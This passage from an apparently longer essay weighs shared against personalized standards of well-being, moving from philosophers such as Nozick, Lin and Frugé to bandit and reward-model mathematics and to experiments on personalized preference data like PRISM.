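| Father returns to the laboratory | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 22 |

If the first column records the balance of pleasure over pain, a hedonist looks only at that column. All three people would have more pleasant lives if they changed course, so according to hedonism they all should. The hedonist can agree that prayer, running and children please different people, but values these things only as sources of pleasure.

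Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives its user a perfectly convincing simulation of reality. If the machine gave the runner exactly the experience of an Olympic final, a hedonist would count the simulation as no worse for her than the real race. Lin thinks the example gives a reason to reject hedonism, because it casts doubt on the idea that people's well-being can differ only if their experiences feel different. Several other philosophers have argued that it gives no such reason.

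On the list theory with equal weights, the monk should leave, the runner should keep training and the father should return to work. The advice now differs from person to person, though all three are judged by the same standard. If the theorist doubled the weight on love and friendship, the father would do better at home, by 28 to 27. The monk is harder to accommodate, because with the other weights kept equal, knowledge would have to count more than ten times as much as each of the other goods before he did better by staying. What he cares about most, his devotion to God, is not on the list. The theorist could add it, but it would then apply to the runner and the father too, whether or not they cared about God.

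A desire theorist has to ask what each person most wants over a whole life. If the monk most wants to keep his vows, the runner to reach the Olympics, and the father to be at home while his children are small, then all three should stay as they are, for three unrelated reasons. If the runner found that she most wanted to be free of training, the same theory would imply that she should stop.

Someone could object that the desire theory also gives everybody one end, satisfied desire. The reply depends on how one states the theory. In Lin's formulation, what is basically good for a person is the object of her desire, once it has come about. The race itself is then good for the runner, whereas a hedonist would say that only the pleasure is.

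Some objective-list theories are less rigid than the one in the table. Lin leans towards an objective list, but he thinks it plausible that one item is something like satisfying one's desires or achieving one's goals. A list with that item would give some weight to the monk's vows. It would leave more room for his own ends the more heavily that item counted relative to the others.

### Frugé on shared explanations and different goods

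Frugé thinks desire theories don't give people enough say in whether satisfying their desires is good for them. People can desire something without caring whether they live a life in which they get it. The monk may still want wine and admiration. If satisfying a desire is good in itself for everyone, then a glass of wine is somewhat good for him, even though he has spent twenty years trying to care less about such things.

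To give him that say, Frugé separates the grounds of value from the connections that make them grounds. His example is a building more than six storeys high in a town where the law allows only five. The building is illegal because of its height, but its height makes it illegal only because of the law. Similarly, if knowledge is good for someone, knowledge is the ground, and the connection is whatever makes knowledge good for her.

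Frugé argues that the connection is always that the subject values the thing as making her own life go better, so he is an invariabilist about connections. But the grounds differ because subjects value different things, so he is a variabilist about grounds. Prayer itself is good for the monk because he values it. Frugé's view therefore explains how one adult's basic goods can differ from another's, which the critic of planning needs and variabilism about species did not provide.

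It also gives Frugé an answer to Lin's argument about infants. He takes valuing to be a simple, felt orientation towards things as good or bad for oneself, which requires no beliefs about value. He thinks infants and dogs have it, since they at least value comfort and a full stomach. The same theory can therefore apply to Baby as he grows up. Frugé accepts that Baby's well-being may change a great deal when he comes to value love or achievement, because he will then have more ways to be harmed and to benefit.

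Objectivists, who think that some things are good for people whatever their attitudes, can agree with Frugé that knowledge itself can be part of a good life. He concedes that this will not satisfy those who deny that people can make things good for themselves by valuing them. They might say that the father's love for his children is good for him whatever his attitude to it.

The view also has an internal difficulty. Frugé counts only what a subject "really" values, which excludes valuations that rest on false beliefs or failures of rationality. If God does not exist, the monk's devotion may rest on a false belief. An atheist who applied the theory could conclude that prayer is not good for the monk and advise him to teach. Filtering people's values more strictly may therefore make the results depend more on the beliefs of whoever does the filtering.

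Lin, who is not a subjectivist, argues that subjectivists do not need to idealize people's attitudes in this way. Without idealization, though, a theory has to count wants that arise from simple mistakes. Desires shaped by deprivation are also a problem for the desire theory, since someone who has learned to expect very little may want very little and count as doing well when she gets it.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

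In Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick reaches a similar conclusion about the diversity of ends by asking what the best possible society would be like. He lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Gandhi and Bobby Fischer, along with the reader and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life is best for each of them. He finds it incredible that one society could be best for all of them, and even more incredible that anyone now knows enough to describe it.

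The argument is that people differ in temperament, interests, abilities and aspirations, so different kinds of life suit them. Some of those lives need very different surroundings. A silent monastery and a noisy artists' colony cannot share a house, and a person cannot live fully in both. The best arrangement would therefore contain many communities.

Nozick's argument is compatible with an objective standard of a good life. He allows that, by objective standards, different lives might be best for different people, or several very different lives might rank equally high for the same person. His conclusion is therefore compatible with invariabilism, the view that a single theory of what makes lives good is right for everyone. A desire theorist would expect Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor to need different lives, and a hedonist could expect it too, so Nozick's list of names is evidence only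 against a single way of life for everyone.

Nozick also argues that even if one society were best for everybody, people and their relationships are too complex for anyone to design it in advance. He prefers what he calls filtering, in which people try out communities, abandon the ones that do not work and improve the others. This is close to Scott's advice to take small steps and watch what happens, although Nozick applies it to the choice of how to live as well as to the means.

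Under the resulting framework, people may found any voluntary community and join any that will admit them, nobody may force a vision of the good life on others, and anyone may leave. A community can have strict rules. For example, a monastery can require silence and obedience, and a commune can abolish private property among its members. The same framework applies to everyone but lets them live as differently as they choose.

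Nozick recognizes that children are a problem for this arrangement. The freedom to leave is of little use to someone who has never heard of the alternatives, but a community may consider it essential to keep its children from hearing of them.

### The regress argument

Nozick's framework is itself a single rule for everyone, and a defender of uniform ends can generalize the point. Suppose an adviser refuses to judge the monk, the runner and the father by one theory of well-being. Instead, she asks each of them which theory they accept and judges their life by that theory. She is still applying one standard to all three: a life goes well if it goes well by the theory its owner accepts.

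Suppose she then finds that the father has never thought about theories of well-being, so she infers his from how he behaves. She needs a rule for when to ask and when to infer, and she will use it for everyone. She could personalize that rule too, but she would then need another rule to decide who gets which version, and so on until she applies some rule to everyone. The defender concludes that those who object to a shared standard must use one themselves.

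The argument seems sound, but it shows very little. If any rule counts as a shared standard, then so does a table that assigns prayer to the monk, racing to the runner and childcare to the father with no reason behind it, and variabilism would be false by definition. Frugé makes a related complaint about L. W. Sumner's requirement that welfare have one nature for all subjects, however varied its sources. That requirement rules out some theories before anyone has argued against them, such as Dale Dorsey's view that what makes things good for creatures that can value differs from what makes them good for creatures that cannot.

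The adviser can therefore grant that she uses one method to find out what is good for each person and still insist that the method doesn't determine the answer. The list in the table left out the monk's devotion, but her method will include it once he tells her about it.

However, procedures also favour some lives over others. Asking people what they want works best for those who have settled wishes and can put them into words. The monk took a vow of obedience so that he would no longer consult his own wishes, and an adviser who asks him for them every month treats them as authoritative when he has tried to give them up. Nozick's framework favours communities that adults join by choice and can leave easily. It is harder on a town whose way of life requires every shop to close on the holy day, because the town cannot compel a newcomer who wants to open a shop that day to join the community.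 John Rawls, following Isaiah Berlin, accepted that no society can make room for every way of life without loss.

This reply shows that no procedure is neutral in its effects, but some effects can be much worse than others. A list that omits devotion gives the monk's central aim no value. An adviser who keeps asking what he wants annoys him, but he can answer that he wants her to stop. One can compare procedures by how many lives they burden, how heavily, and whether the people affected can do anything about it. By those measures, both the adviser's method and Nozick's framework leave much more room for different ends than the fixed list does.

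The framework and the adviser's method are different kinds of rule, though. The framework only limits what people may do to each other, as a traffic code does, whereas the adviser's method scores lives, since it implies that one person's life is going better than another's or better than it went last year. Someone trying to raise that score could still do harm by misreading what the monk wants. They could also harm him by nudging him towards wants that are easier to satisfy, because the openness of a desire theory protects people's ends only while those ends remain their own.

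### A true theory and the right to act on it

Even if hedonism is true, somebody knows it is, and the monk would have a better life as a teacher, it does not follow that this person may make him leave the monastery. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if she is right that the operation would save his life. People can also have authority over a decision they get wrong, as when parents set a young child's bedtime after misjudging how much sleep the child needs.

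Nozick similarly distinguishes three kinds of people who believe they know the best way to live. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern, missionary utopians try to persuade everyone to adopt it, and existential utopians only want it to exist somewhere, so that those who like it can live by it. All three could hold the same theory with equal confidence. Nozick's framework allows missionary and existential utopianism but not the imperialistic kind.

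One objection to intervening, even to make someone better off, is that autonomy is itself a part of well-being. It belongs to the typical objective list that Fletcher describes, alongside pleasure, knowledge and friendship. On that view, forcing the monk out takes away some of his well-being, but enough pleasure and friendship could make up for it. If he instead has a right to decide, no gain to his well-being, however large, entitles anyone by itself to override him. Nozick thought of rights in this way, as limits on what people may do in pursuit of good results.

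Anyone who applies a theory to everyone also needs good grounds for believing it. Fletcher is sure that the correct theory will be an objective list theory, Lin is inclined to agree, and Frugé argues for a form of subjectivism. Because informed people are so divided, an official who picks one theory has a considerable chance of being wrong, and the mistake would affect everyone under that official's authority.

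The critic of high-modernist planning can therefore accept that one theory of well-being is true of everyone and still object to imposing it on anyone. Personalizing the theory would not answer that objection, because someone who correctly concluded that the monk's well-being consists in prayer would have no more right to lock him in the chapel than to force him out of it.

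## The mathematics of a shared objective with tailored actions

Anyone who builds an adviser for many people has to combine the different things that matter in a life into one score. In the formulas engineers use, the weights on those things have a subscript for the person if each person has their own standard, and no such subscript if everyone shares one. We can use algebra to work out what happens to someone whom a shared standard doesn't fit, and how much of a "personal" objective still comes from other people, though it can't settle which theory of well-being is true.

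### The contextual bandit

The contextual bandit is the usual model of a system that chooses actions person by person. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it. In the contextual version, she also gets some information before each pull, and the best machine may depend on that information.

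Applied to the wellness assistant, each round has four steps:

1. A person arrives with features x, which can include her age, her working hours and everything she has told the assistant.
2. The system picks an action a, such as a plan for her month.
3. It observes the outcome y of that action, but not what the other actions would have led to.
4. It updates its estimates of how each action turns out for people with features like hers.

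Because of the third step, the system must sometimes try actions that don't look best, or it would never correct ratings that were too low.

The outcome can consist of several numbers. Suppose the company drops its single satisfaction question and measures three goods, pleasure, achievement and relationships, each from 0 to 10. To compare plans it needs a weight for each good. Its score is then w·y, which means multiplying each outcome by its weight and adding up the results. For a person with features x, the system chooses

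a\*(x) = the action a that maximizes E[w·y | x, a],

where E stands for the expected value, given her features and the action.

The features x affect the choice only by changing the predicted outcomes. They can be as detailed as anyone likes, and two people may get entirely different plans. But w has no subscript, so the same weights apply to everyone. Whatever a user says about her priorities becomes part of x and does not change w.

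A personal objective replaces w with w_u, where u is the user. The objective is personal if two people with exactly the same outcomes can get different scores, which can't happen with a shared w. This is a better test than looking for the subscript, because an engineer could write the personal weights as w(x), a single function that applies to everybody.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are two more invented users. Ana is a young cellist preparing for orchestra auditions, and Ben works in an office. The company gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and achievement and relationships 0.2 each. Ben's own weights match the company's. Ana's are 0.1 for pleasure, 0.8 for achievement and 0.1 for relationships.

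Before the company tailors anything, Ana and Ben both get a standard plan. Afterwards, the system can also offer Ana a leisure plan with shorter practice hours or a demanding training plan, and can offer Ben a tailored plan.

| Plan | Pleasure, achievement, relationships | Shared score | Score by the person's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, standard | 5, 5, 4 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Ana, leisure | 8, 2, 5 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
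| Ana, training | 3, 9, 3 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Ben, standard | 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ben, tailored | 7, 4, 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The leisure plan's shared score, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2. Since that is the highest shared score Ana can get, the system moves her to that plan. Her score rises from 4.8 to 6.2 by the company's weights and falls from 4.9 to 2.9 by her own. Ben's score rises by 1.8 by both the company's weights and his own.

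The company's average rises from 4.6 to 6.2. With each person's own weights, the average instead falls from 4.65 to 4.55. Ben's gain almost cancels Ana's loss, so even someone who looked at this second average might miss what happened to her.

More accurate predictions wouldn't help Ana. The shared weights rank her three plans in the opposite order from her own weights, so the better the system predicts her outcomes, the more reliably it picks the plan she would rank last. A less accurate system that left her on the standard plan would have been better for her, judged by her own weights.

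If the company switched to personal weights, Ana would get the training plan and the average under each person's own weights would rise to 7.0. But the shared average would be 5.2, one point lower than if the company sent her to leisure, so a manager who watched only the shared score would think the change had failed.

A defender of the shared theory denies that Ana's weights measure her good. On that view, the 2.9 measures how well the leisure plan fits her opinions, and her life has improved by 1.4. The arithmetic is the same whoever is right, but the company could not detect a mistake in its weights from its figures, because it used those weights to compute them.

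The example also depends on replacing the satisfaction question, which let Ana do the weighing herself. By her own weights, she would have answered about 3 under the leisure plan, and training on her answers would have steered the assistant away from that plan.

### When shared weights do no harm

Shared and personal weights don't always conflict. If one plan gives a person more of every good than another plan does, any set of positive weights will favour it. More sleep may well give an exhausted nurse more pleasure, better work and easier company at home, in which case it hardly matters whose weights the system uses.

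Problems arise when the options involve trade-offs. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) studies bandits in which each action has several outcomes and each user scores an action by a weighted sum of those outcomes, using her own weights. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option beats it on every outcome. All three of Ana's plans are Pareto optimal, as are several restaurants in the paper's example, where one diner wants a tasty meal and another wants a cheap one.

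The paper measures failure by regret, the gap between the score of the best action and the score of the action taken, added up over all rounds. It proves that if at least two options are Pareto optimal, any method that ignores the user's preferences when choosing will, for some preferences, have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This holds however much the method learns about the options.

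The theorem covers methods that follow one policy for all users, and its model has no features x, but Ana's loss grows in the same way. By her own weights, the training plan would give her 7.8 and the leisure plan gives her 2.9, so she loses 4.9 every month, or 58.8 over a year. More data about her won't reduce this loss while w stays fixed.

### Learning a person's own weights

Cao and colleagues also show that a system can do much better if it estimates the user's weights. In the easier case, she reveals her preferences after each action, and the algorithm keeps a running average of them. It also adds an exploration bonus to each action's estimated outcomes so that it keeps testing actions it has seldom used. After t rounds and N tries of an action, the bonus is roughly √(log t / N). The algorithm doesn't add a bonus to the preference estimates, because her reports don't depend on which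 action it chose. Total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and errors about her preferences add at most a constant.

In the harder case, Ana never states her weights, and the system infers them from her overall ratings and her ratings of the separate outcomes, which a survey might collect as hotel surveys do. If her ratings were perfectly precise, two months of them would be enough. Her weights add up to 1, so an overall rating of 4.9 for outcomes of (5, 5, 4) means that relationships have a weight of 0.1. Her overall rating of 2.9 for the leisure month then implies weights of 0.1 for pleasure and 0.8 for achievement. The company could work out that she would prefer the training plan without putting her on it. Real ratings are noisy, so it would need many more months of them.

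These results assume that preferences and outcomes are independent. Cao and colleagues defend this by noting that a diner's taste doesn't alter a restaurant's location or prices. The assumption is much harder to defend for advice about how to live. How much pleasure Ana gets from an evening off depends on how much she cares about her auditions, and a year of leisure might change what she cares about. Similarly, the assistant's advice could change what Wen wanted from her doctorate.

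Asking people to rank their priorities doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) considers users who open with requests such as "cheap and clean hotel". In this model, a user is more likely to name a goal first if it has a higher weight, but adding the same amount to every weight leaves the chance of each ranking unchanged.

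Adding the same amount to every weight can still change which plan is best. Suppose Ana could also have a balanced plan with outcomes of (6, 6, 6). By her own weights it scores 6.0, below the training plan's 7.8. Adding 1 to each weight gives 1.1, 1.8 and 1.1, and the balanced plan then scores 24.0 to the training plan's 22.8. Someone with these weights would put achievement first exactly as often as Ana does, but achievement would be a much smaller share of their total weight. The paper proves that a system relying on such rankings alone will have regret proportional to the number of rounds for some users. To fix this, it combines the rankings with overall ratings.

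A company can, in principle, learn each user's weights. But in the paper, all users' weights apply to the same list of goals, which someone drew up in advance.

### A shared reward basis

Developers of conversational programs often learn the list from data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, personalize a reward model, the learned function that scores a program's replies, by splitting it into a common part and a personal part. The value of a reply to user u is

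r_u = e · V · w_u.

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- e is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the paper's experiments, by which an existing reward model represents a conversation and a candidate reply.
- V is the shared reward basis, a table that converts those numbers into a handful of scores, one for each of its columns.
- w_u is the user's set of weights on the scores. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

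The columns of V are the dimensions that best explain people's choices between pairs of replies, and the fitting procedure doesn't label them as pleasure or achievement. It assumes that the probability of a user preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between the two replies' rewards. If the difference is 0, the user is equally likely to choose either reply. If it is 2, the user has about an 88 percent chance of choosing the reply with the higher reward. The procedure adjusts V and the weights of all the initial users together to make their actual choices as probable as possible.

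For a new user, the developers freeze V and estimate only her weights. If V has ten columns, they estimate ten numbers for her instead of 4,096, so the method can work with very little data. Bose and colleagues tested it on PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models rated by people from 75 countries, where new users supplied fewer than four examples each on average. Researchers disagree about how accurately such models predict real people's choices.

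LoRe personalizes the third of the five levels, the weights on goods. It doesn't sort people by age or nationality, which is an advantage because two people who share both can have very different weights. The goods themselves are the columns of V. A new user has no influence on those, because the developers settled them using data from earlier users.

### Concerns outside the basis

Suppose V has columns for warmth and brevity only. Tomas, the widower, cares about warmth, but he cares more that a reply respects his year of mourning. His true weights are 0.4 on warmth, 0.6 on respect for the mourning and nothing on brevity. He is choosing between two replies:

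| Reply | Warmth | Brevity | Respect for mourning | Tomas's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful invitation to go out | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
| A plain acknowledgement of his loss | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7.4 |

By his own weights, Tomas clearly prefers the acknowledgement. But the replies are equally brief and the invitation is warmer, so no allowed set of weights on warmth and brevity can rank the acknowledgement higher. At best, the system could ignore warmth and rate the two replies equally. Observing more of Tomas's choices would make the estimates of his two weights more precise but would not change this.

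The error may go unnoticed for a long time. If the more respectful replies Tomas chose in the past were usually also the warmer ones, the fitting procedure would put most of his weight on warmth and predict many of his choices correctly. It would go wrong when a message was warm but not respectful, such as one telling him that his wife would have wanted him to go dancing. In general, the system approximates what a user cares about with the combination of columns in V that best matches the user's observed choices.

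Rare concerns are the most likely to be missing. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses recommender systems that fill in missing ratings by assuming that a few patterns explain most people's tastes. A minority's preferences may be harder to learn when they differ from the mainstream. The simplest way to complete the table of ratings can then be to set every estimated rating of the minority's favourite items to zero. The paper considers a remedy in which many majority users deliberately interact with those items, so that zeros are no longer the simplest solution. Tomas would then depend on strangers to register his concerns, which they don't share.

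Developers can also act on this. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *One Adapts to Any* that training for average performance often neglects people with unusual needs. During training, they give more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly, and they adjust the shared reward functions as well as the personal weights. This should make a rare concern more likely to get its own dimension, provided someone in the training data has it.

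### Opposite tastes on one dimension

Even when V includes a concern, nonnegative weights may not be able to represent users who disagree about its direction. Suppose V has a single column, for bluntness, in which a blunt reply scores 8 and a gentle one 2. Wen likes blunt replies and Tomas dislikes them. Any positive weight leaves the blunt reply ahead, and a weight of zero produces a tie, so a system limited to these weights can't represent Tomas's preference. A weight of −1 changes the scores to −8 and −2, so the gentle reply scores higher.

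*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with 60 artificial users. Each user had likes and dislikes on ten stylistic dimensions, and all of them judged the same 1,200 replies. For 37 percent of the distinct pairs of replies, some users disagreed about which reply was better. With one column, LoRe predicted 51 percent of choices correctly, which is about chance. A version that allowed negative weights reached 89 percent. LoRe with two columns also reached 89 percent, because one column can reward what the other penalizes.

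A developer can fix the problem by adding columns to V or by allowing negative weights. Negative weights make the shared part of the standard more flexible but harder to inspect. With them, the developer can mix the columns of V together, adjust everyone's weights to match, and get exactly the same rewards as before, so an engineer can't say what any single column stands for.

Whether a weight can be negative is a substantive question for a theory of well-being. Someone who thinks pleasure is good for everyone will regard non-negative weights as correct. A desire theorist can't assume this, because an ascetic might want less comfort for its own sake. Requiring non-negative weights, which looks like a technical convenience, would then exclude the ascetic.

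### Shrinkage towards the average

Personal weights also tend to resemble everyone else's because each user supplies so little data. Suppose the assistant has five observations of how Ana weighs the three goods, and treats what it knows about the population as worth another 20. A standard estimate is then

estimated weights = (5 × Ana's observed average + 20 × population average) / 25.

Only 20 percent of the estimate comes from Ana's observations, and the other 80 percent comes from the population average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". If her observations match her true weights and the population average equals the company's original weights, the estimate for her is 0.50 on pleasure, 0.32 on achievement and 0.18 on relationships, even though her true weight on achievement is 0.8.

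With those estimated weights, the leisure plan scores 5.54 and the training plan 4.92, so the system still assigns Ana the leisure plan. The training plan scores higher only from the ninth observation, when her own data count for 31 percent of the estimate. If the company asks its questions once a month, it will treat her for most of a year as if she differed only slightly from Ben, even though its official objective is now hers.

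Shrinkage is useful because five noisy answers can mislead, and for most users the population average is a sensible correction. In the simplest statistical model, the number 20 is the variance of the noise in one observation divided by the variance of the real differences between people. The more alike the other users are, the larger this number becomes, so Ana needs more evidence to establish that she is different in a population of people like Ben than in one full of cellists.

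Several methods pull their estimates of each user's preferences towards the population. Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, and they penalize large deviations. Cai and colleagues start every user from the same learned weights and adjust them in a few steps using that user's few examples. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that LoRe estimates each person in isolation and so fails to use what people have in common. They represent a user's preferences as a range of possibilities, give more weight to her clearer choices, and draw the result towards a set of patterns learned from everyone. The estimate can then end up close to a pattern that suits her rather than to one overall average, but only if enough other people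 share that pattern.

Shrinkage fades as data accumulate, unlike a gap in V. With 180 observations, Ana's own data would make up 90 percent of the estimate. A company could also ask her directly, or use a weaker prior for people who say they are unusual. A weaker prior would let noise cause more errors, including for some people who are in fact ordinary.

### Kang's user-diversity condition

A shared basis does have an advantage for unusual users, because other people's choices can help the system learn the dimensions that matter to them. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows when this works. It assumes that user i's reward for a reply is λ_i·φ, where φ is a shared set of dimensions and λ_i is that user's weights. The system starts out knowing neither φ nor λ_i.

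The condition is that users' weights must together span every direction in which a mistake about the shared dimensions could change the best reply for someone. For example, if no user gave any weight to achievement, users' choices would not show whether the system was scoring achievement correctly.

To state the condition as a formula, let g be the difference between a mistaken version of the shared dimensions and the true one, for a given reply. Kang considers mistaken versions that leave every user's weights within a distance r of the truth and still cause at least a fixed amount of regret. Then

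d(r) = inf E[gᵀ G g], with G = E[λλᵀ],

where "inf" means the lowest value over all such mistakes and over all possible truths. The quantity gᵀGg is the average of (λ·g)² across users, which measures how far the mistake changes their scores. The condition is

lim inf d(r) > 0 as r approaches 0.

Mistakes that matter must show up in people's choices. The simpler condition E[λλᵀ] ≻ 0 is enough to guarantee this. It means that for every direction of error, some users have weights that would reveal it.

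Kang proves that if the condition holds, a simple learner that always fits the data so far and acts on the result has a total regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This failure is mild compared with Ana's, because logarithmic growth allows the loss per round to shrink towards zero, while hers stays at 4.9.

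The condition can also hold by a very small margin. Suppose one user in a thousand gives achievement a weight of 0.8 and the rest give it none. The average squared weight on achievement is then 0.001 × 0.64 = 0.00064. This is positive, so the condition holds, other things being equal, but evidence about achievement will arrive slowly. The limit on regret in Kang's theorem grows as wrong versions become harder to tell from the truth. Even in a simulation with ten users whose weights covered all ten dimensions, the learner still made occasional mistakes after 100,000 rounds, and in one of three runs after more than 379,000.

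Two of Kang's assumptions matter for well-being. Each user's best reply must beat the second-best by some minimum margin, which may not be true of someone torn between two ways of living. Everyone's concerns must also already lie within the shared dimensions. A developer can therefore use the theorem to determine when a system can learn those dimensions from a varied population, but it does not help Tomas if there are too few dimensions to include his concerns.

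### Errors that everyone shares

Errors in individual weights mostly cancel across many users, since the system might overrate pleasure for one user and underrate it for another. An error in V, or in a shared w, pushes everyone the same way. Even users with different weights are exposed to an error in V, because all their weights rely on the same judgment about what can count. If the individual errors are independent with variance s² and the shared error has variance c², the average error across N users has variance c² + s²/N. As the number of users grows, s²/N approaches zero, leaving c².

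To illustrate the risk, suppose there are four theories of well-being, exactly one of which is right for everyone, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A company with 4,000 users could impose one theory on all of them or assign each theory to 1,000 people.

| | One theory for all | Each theory for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share served by the right theory | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that everyone gets a wrong theory | 75% | 0% |
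| Chance that everyone gets the right theory | 25% | 0% |

Both policies serve the same expected share of people well. Spreading the theories removes the risk of failing everybody but gives up the chance of serving everybody well. Someone who cares only about the expected number of people served well has no reason to prefer either policy. Someone else might think a universal mistake is more than four thousand times as bad as a mistake about one person, perhaps because a society in which nobody lives well has no examples to learn from. That person should spread the theories.

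The comparison also depends on its assumptions. If one theory had a 40 percent chance of being right and the others 20 percent each, imposing the most likely theory on everyone would raise the expected share of people served by the right one to 40 percent, while an even split would leave it at 25 percent. The theories overlap, too. Most of them count a happy friendship as good for a person, so being served by a wrong theory is rarely a complete loss. Assigning theories by lot would also be a strange way to treat people, because the company would know in advance that it was giving three quarters of them the wrong one.

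Users could instead choose for themselves. If each had a better than one in four chance of picking the right theory, the expected share who picked it would rise above 25 percent, and if they chose independently, it would be very unlikely that everyone chose wrongly. Their choices might not be independent if they had all spent the previous year talking to the same assistant.

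## Controlled experiments on tailored tactics and tailored objectives

Ana's leisure plan is a hypothetical example of what an unusual person could lose under a shared objective. Whether real people lose anything this way depends on how much their standards differ and whether a system can learn those differences from their behavior. Researchers have tested this by giving reward models a separate objective for each user and checking whether the models get better at predicting that user's choices. Health trials often tailor the tactic instead and judge everyone by the same outcome. These trials can show that tailoring helps people reach a target, but not that the target suits them.

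### Two datasets that preserve disagreement

Ordinary training data can't be used to compare shared and personal objectives, because developers merge people's judgements before the model learns from them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) explains that the usual method assumes people have the same preferences and resolves disagreements by majority vote or by combining rankings. If three people prefer a blunt reply and two prefer a gentle one, the reward model learns only that the blunt reply is better.

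PRISM, the dataset on which Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, keeps each person's judgements separate. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,500 people produced it. Each participant wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave and described their own values. They then talked to language models about anything they liked, something important to them, or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the highest-rated model. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations. The sample is varied but leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. The researchers also told the models to keep their replies under 50 words.

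Community Alignment is larger, with about 15,000 participants in five countries. Both datasets record which replies people prefer, so a participant's view of what makes a life go well shows up only if it affects that preference.

### Separating the population from the person

Eldagla and colleagues used both datasets to find out whether personal objectives improve predictions. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, starts from LoRe's formula, in which users share a set of scoring dimensions and differ in how they weight them. It then splits each user's weights into two parts:

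w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Here w̄ is the same for the whole population, and δ_u is user u's departure from it. If the population's weight on warmth is 0.5 and Tomas's is 0.7, his personal term for warmth is 0.2. If the researchers set all his personal terms to zero, he gets the population's objective. The model should then predict his choices less well if those terms contain real information about him.

The researchers measured accuracy on choices they had held back from training, where guessing would get 50 percent right. They took 200 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English, with a median of 225. An existing reward model predicted 64.0 percent of the held-back choices, and the new model predicted about 67 percent, a gain of 3.0 percentage points.

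That gain came almost entirely from the population's weights. Setting every personal term to zero lowered accuracy by 0.0007 (±0.0019 across repeated runs), a difference of about seven in 10,000 choices.

The personal terms still added nothing when the researchers removed the method's penalty on large departures from the population, which might have suppressed real differences. They also didn't help for the 141 users who had made at least 200 comparisons, or for the 37 who had made at least 250.

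Personal terms also failed to improve accuracy for new users. The researchers trained the model on 140 people, froze the shared parts, and learned personal terms for 60 others. With five comparisons per person, the personal terms lowered accuracy from 66.6 percent to 65.4 percent, because they mostly fitted noise. With 50 comparisons, accuracy was 66.1 percent, still slightly below the accuracy of the population's objective alone.

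On PRISM, the researchers found that a participant's own objective predicted their choices about as well as the objective of another participant picked at random. If Wen and Tomas had been typical participants, a company could have swapped their objectives with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

The population's objective predicted 63.3 percent of the held-back PRISM choices, compared with 59.0 percent for the existing reward model. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a different model, trained on pooled PRISM judgements, predicted 64.0 percent of choices by people it had no data on. So a system can predict a stranger's preferences somewhat better than chance, but it gets more than a third of the choices wrong. Those errors could reflect personal standards that the models failed to learn, or noise.

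### Planted preferences

Personal preferences will appear to make no difference if a method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested their method on preferences they had planted.

One test used the artificial users whose opposite tastes LoRe couldn't represent with a single dimension. A user's own objective predicted that user's choices 40 percentage points better than another user's objective did. For the other test, which used the real PRISM replies, the researchers divided users into two groups and altered the numbers that represent the replies so that one group favoured a quality and the other disliked it equally. Accuracy was 54 percent without this change and 83 percent with it.

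The table compares personal objectives with a single objective for everybody. The figures for artificial users come from a single run, and those for PRISM come from the test with a randomly chosen quality.

| Data | One objective for everybody | Personal objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users with opposing tastes | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM replies with planted opposing tastes | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM replies with nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
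| Community Alignment, unaltered | 67% | 67% |

The planted PRISM preferences were detectable with only 15 comparisons per user, so lack of data can't fully explain the null result, at least if real participants differed as sharply as the planted groups did.

Real differences may be much weaker than that. Most PRISM participants supplied little data, enough to reveal a strong preference but perhaps not a slight one. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own preferences.

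Another limit would remain even with more data. Eldagla and colleagues represented every reply with the numbers from one existing reward model, and they planted their preferences in those same numbers. The controls therefore show that the method can find a preference the numbers capture, but not that the numbers capture everything people care about. If the numbers leave out respect for Tomas's mourning, the method will miss it. The researchers say that their null results concern what the method can recover, "rather than the absence of individual preferences".

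### Agreement about replies and agreement about lives

Eldagla and colleagues compared the population's objective, which participants seem to have agreed on, with eleven named qualities. It was most closely aligned with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. These labels are tentative because the researchers defined each quality using contrasting examples written by a language model, and the result for "repetition" reversed when a different model wrote the examples.

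If the labels are roughly right, though, the shared objective consists largely of qualities that people with opposing aims can all want. Wen and Tomas might both prefer the clearer of two replies about grief while disagreeing about what would make the coming year a good one. They would look alike even after a thousand such choices. A choice between two equally clear replies, one encouraging Wen to protect her thesis and the other her evenings, could tell them apart.

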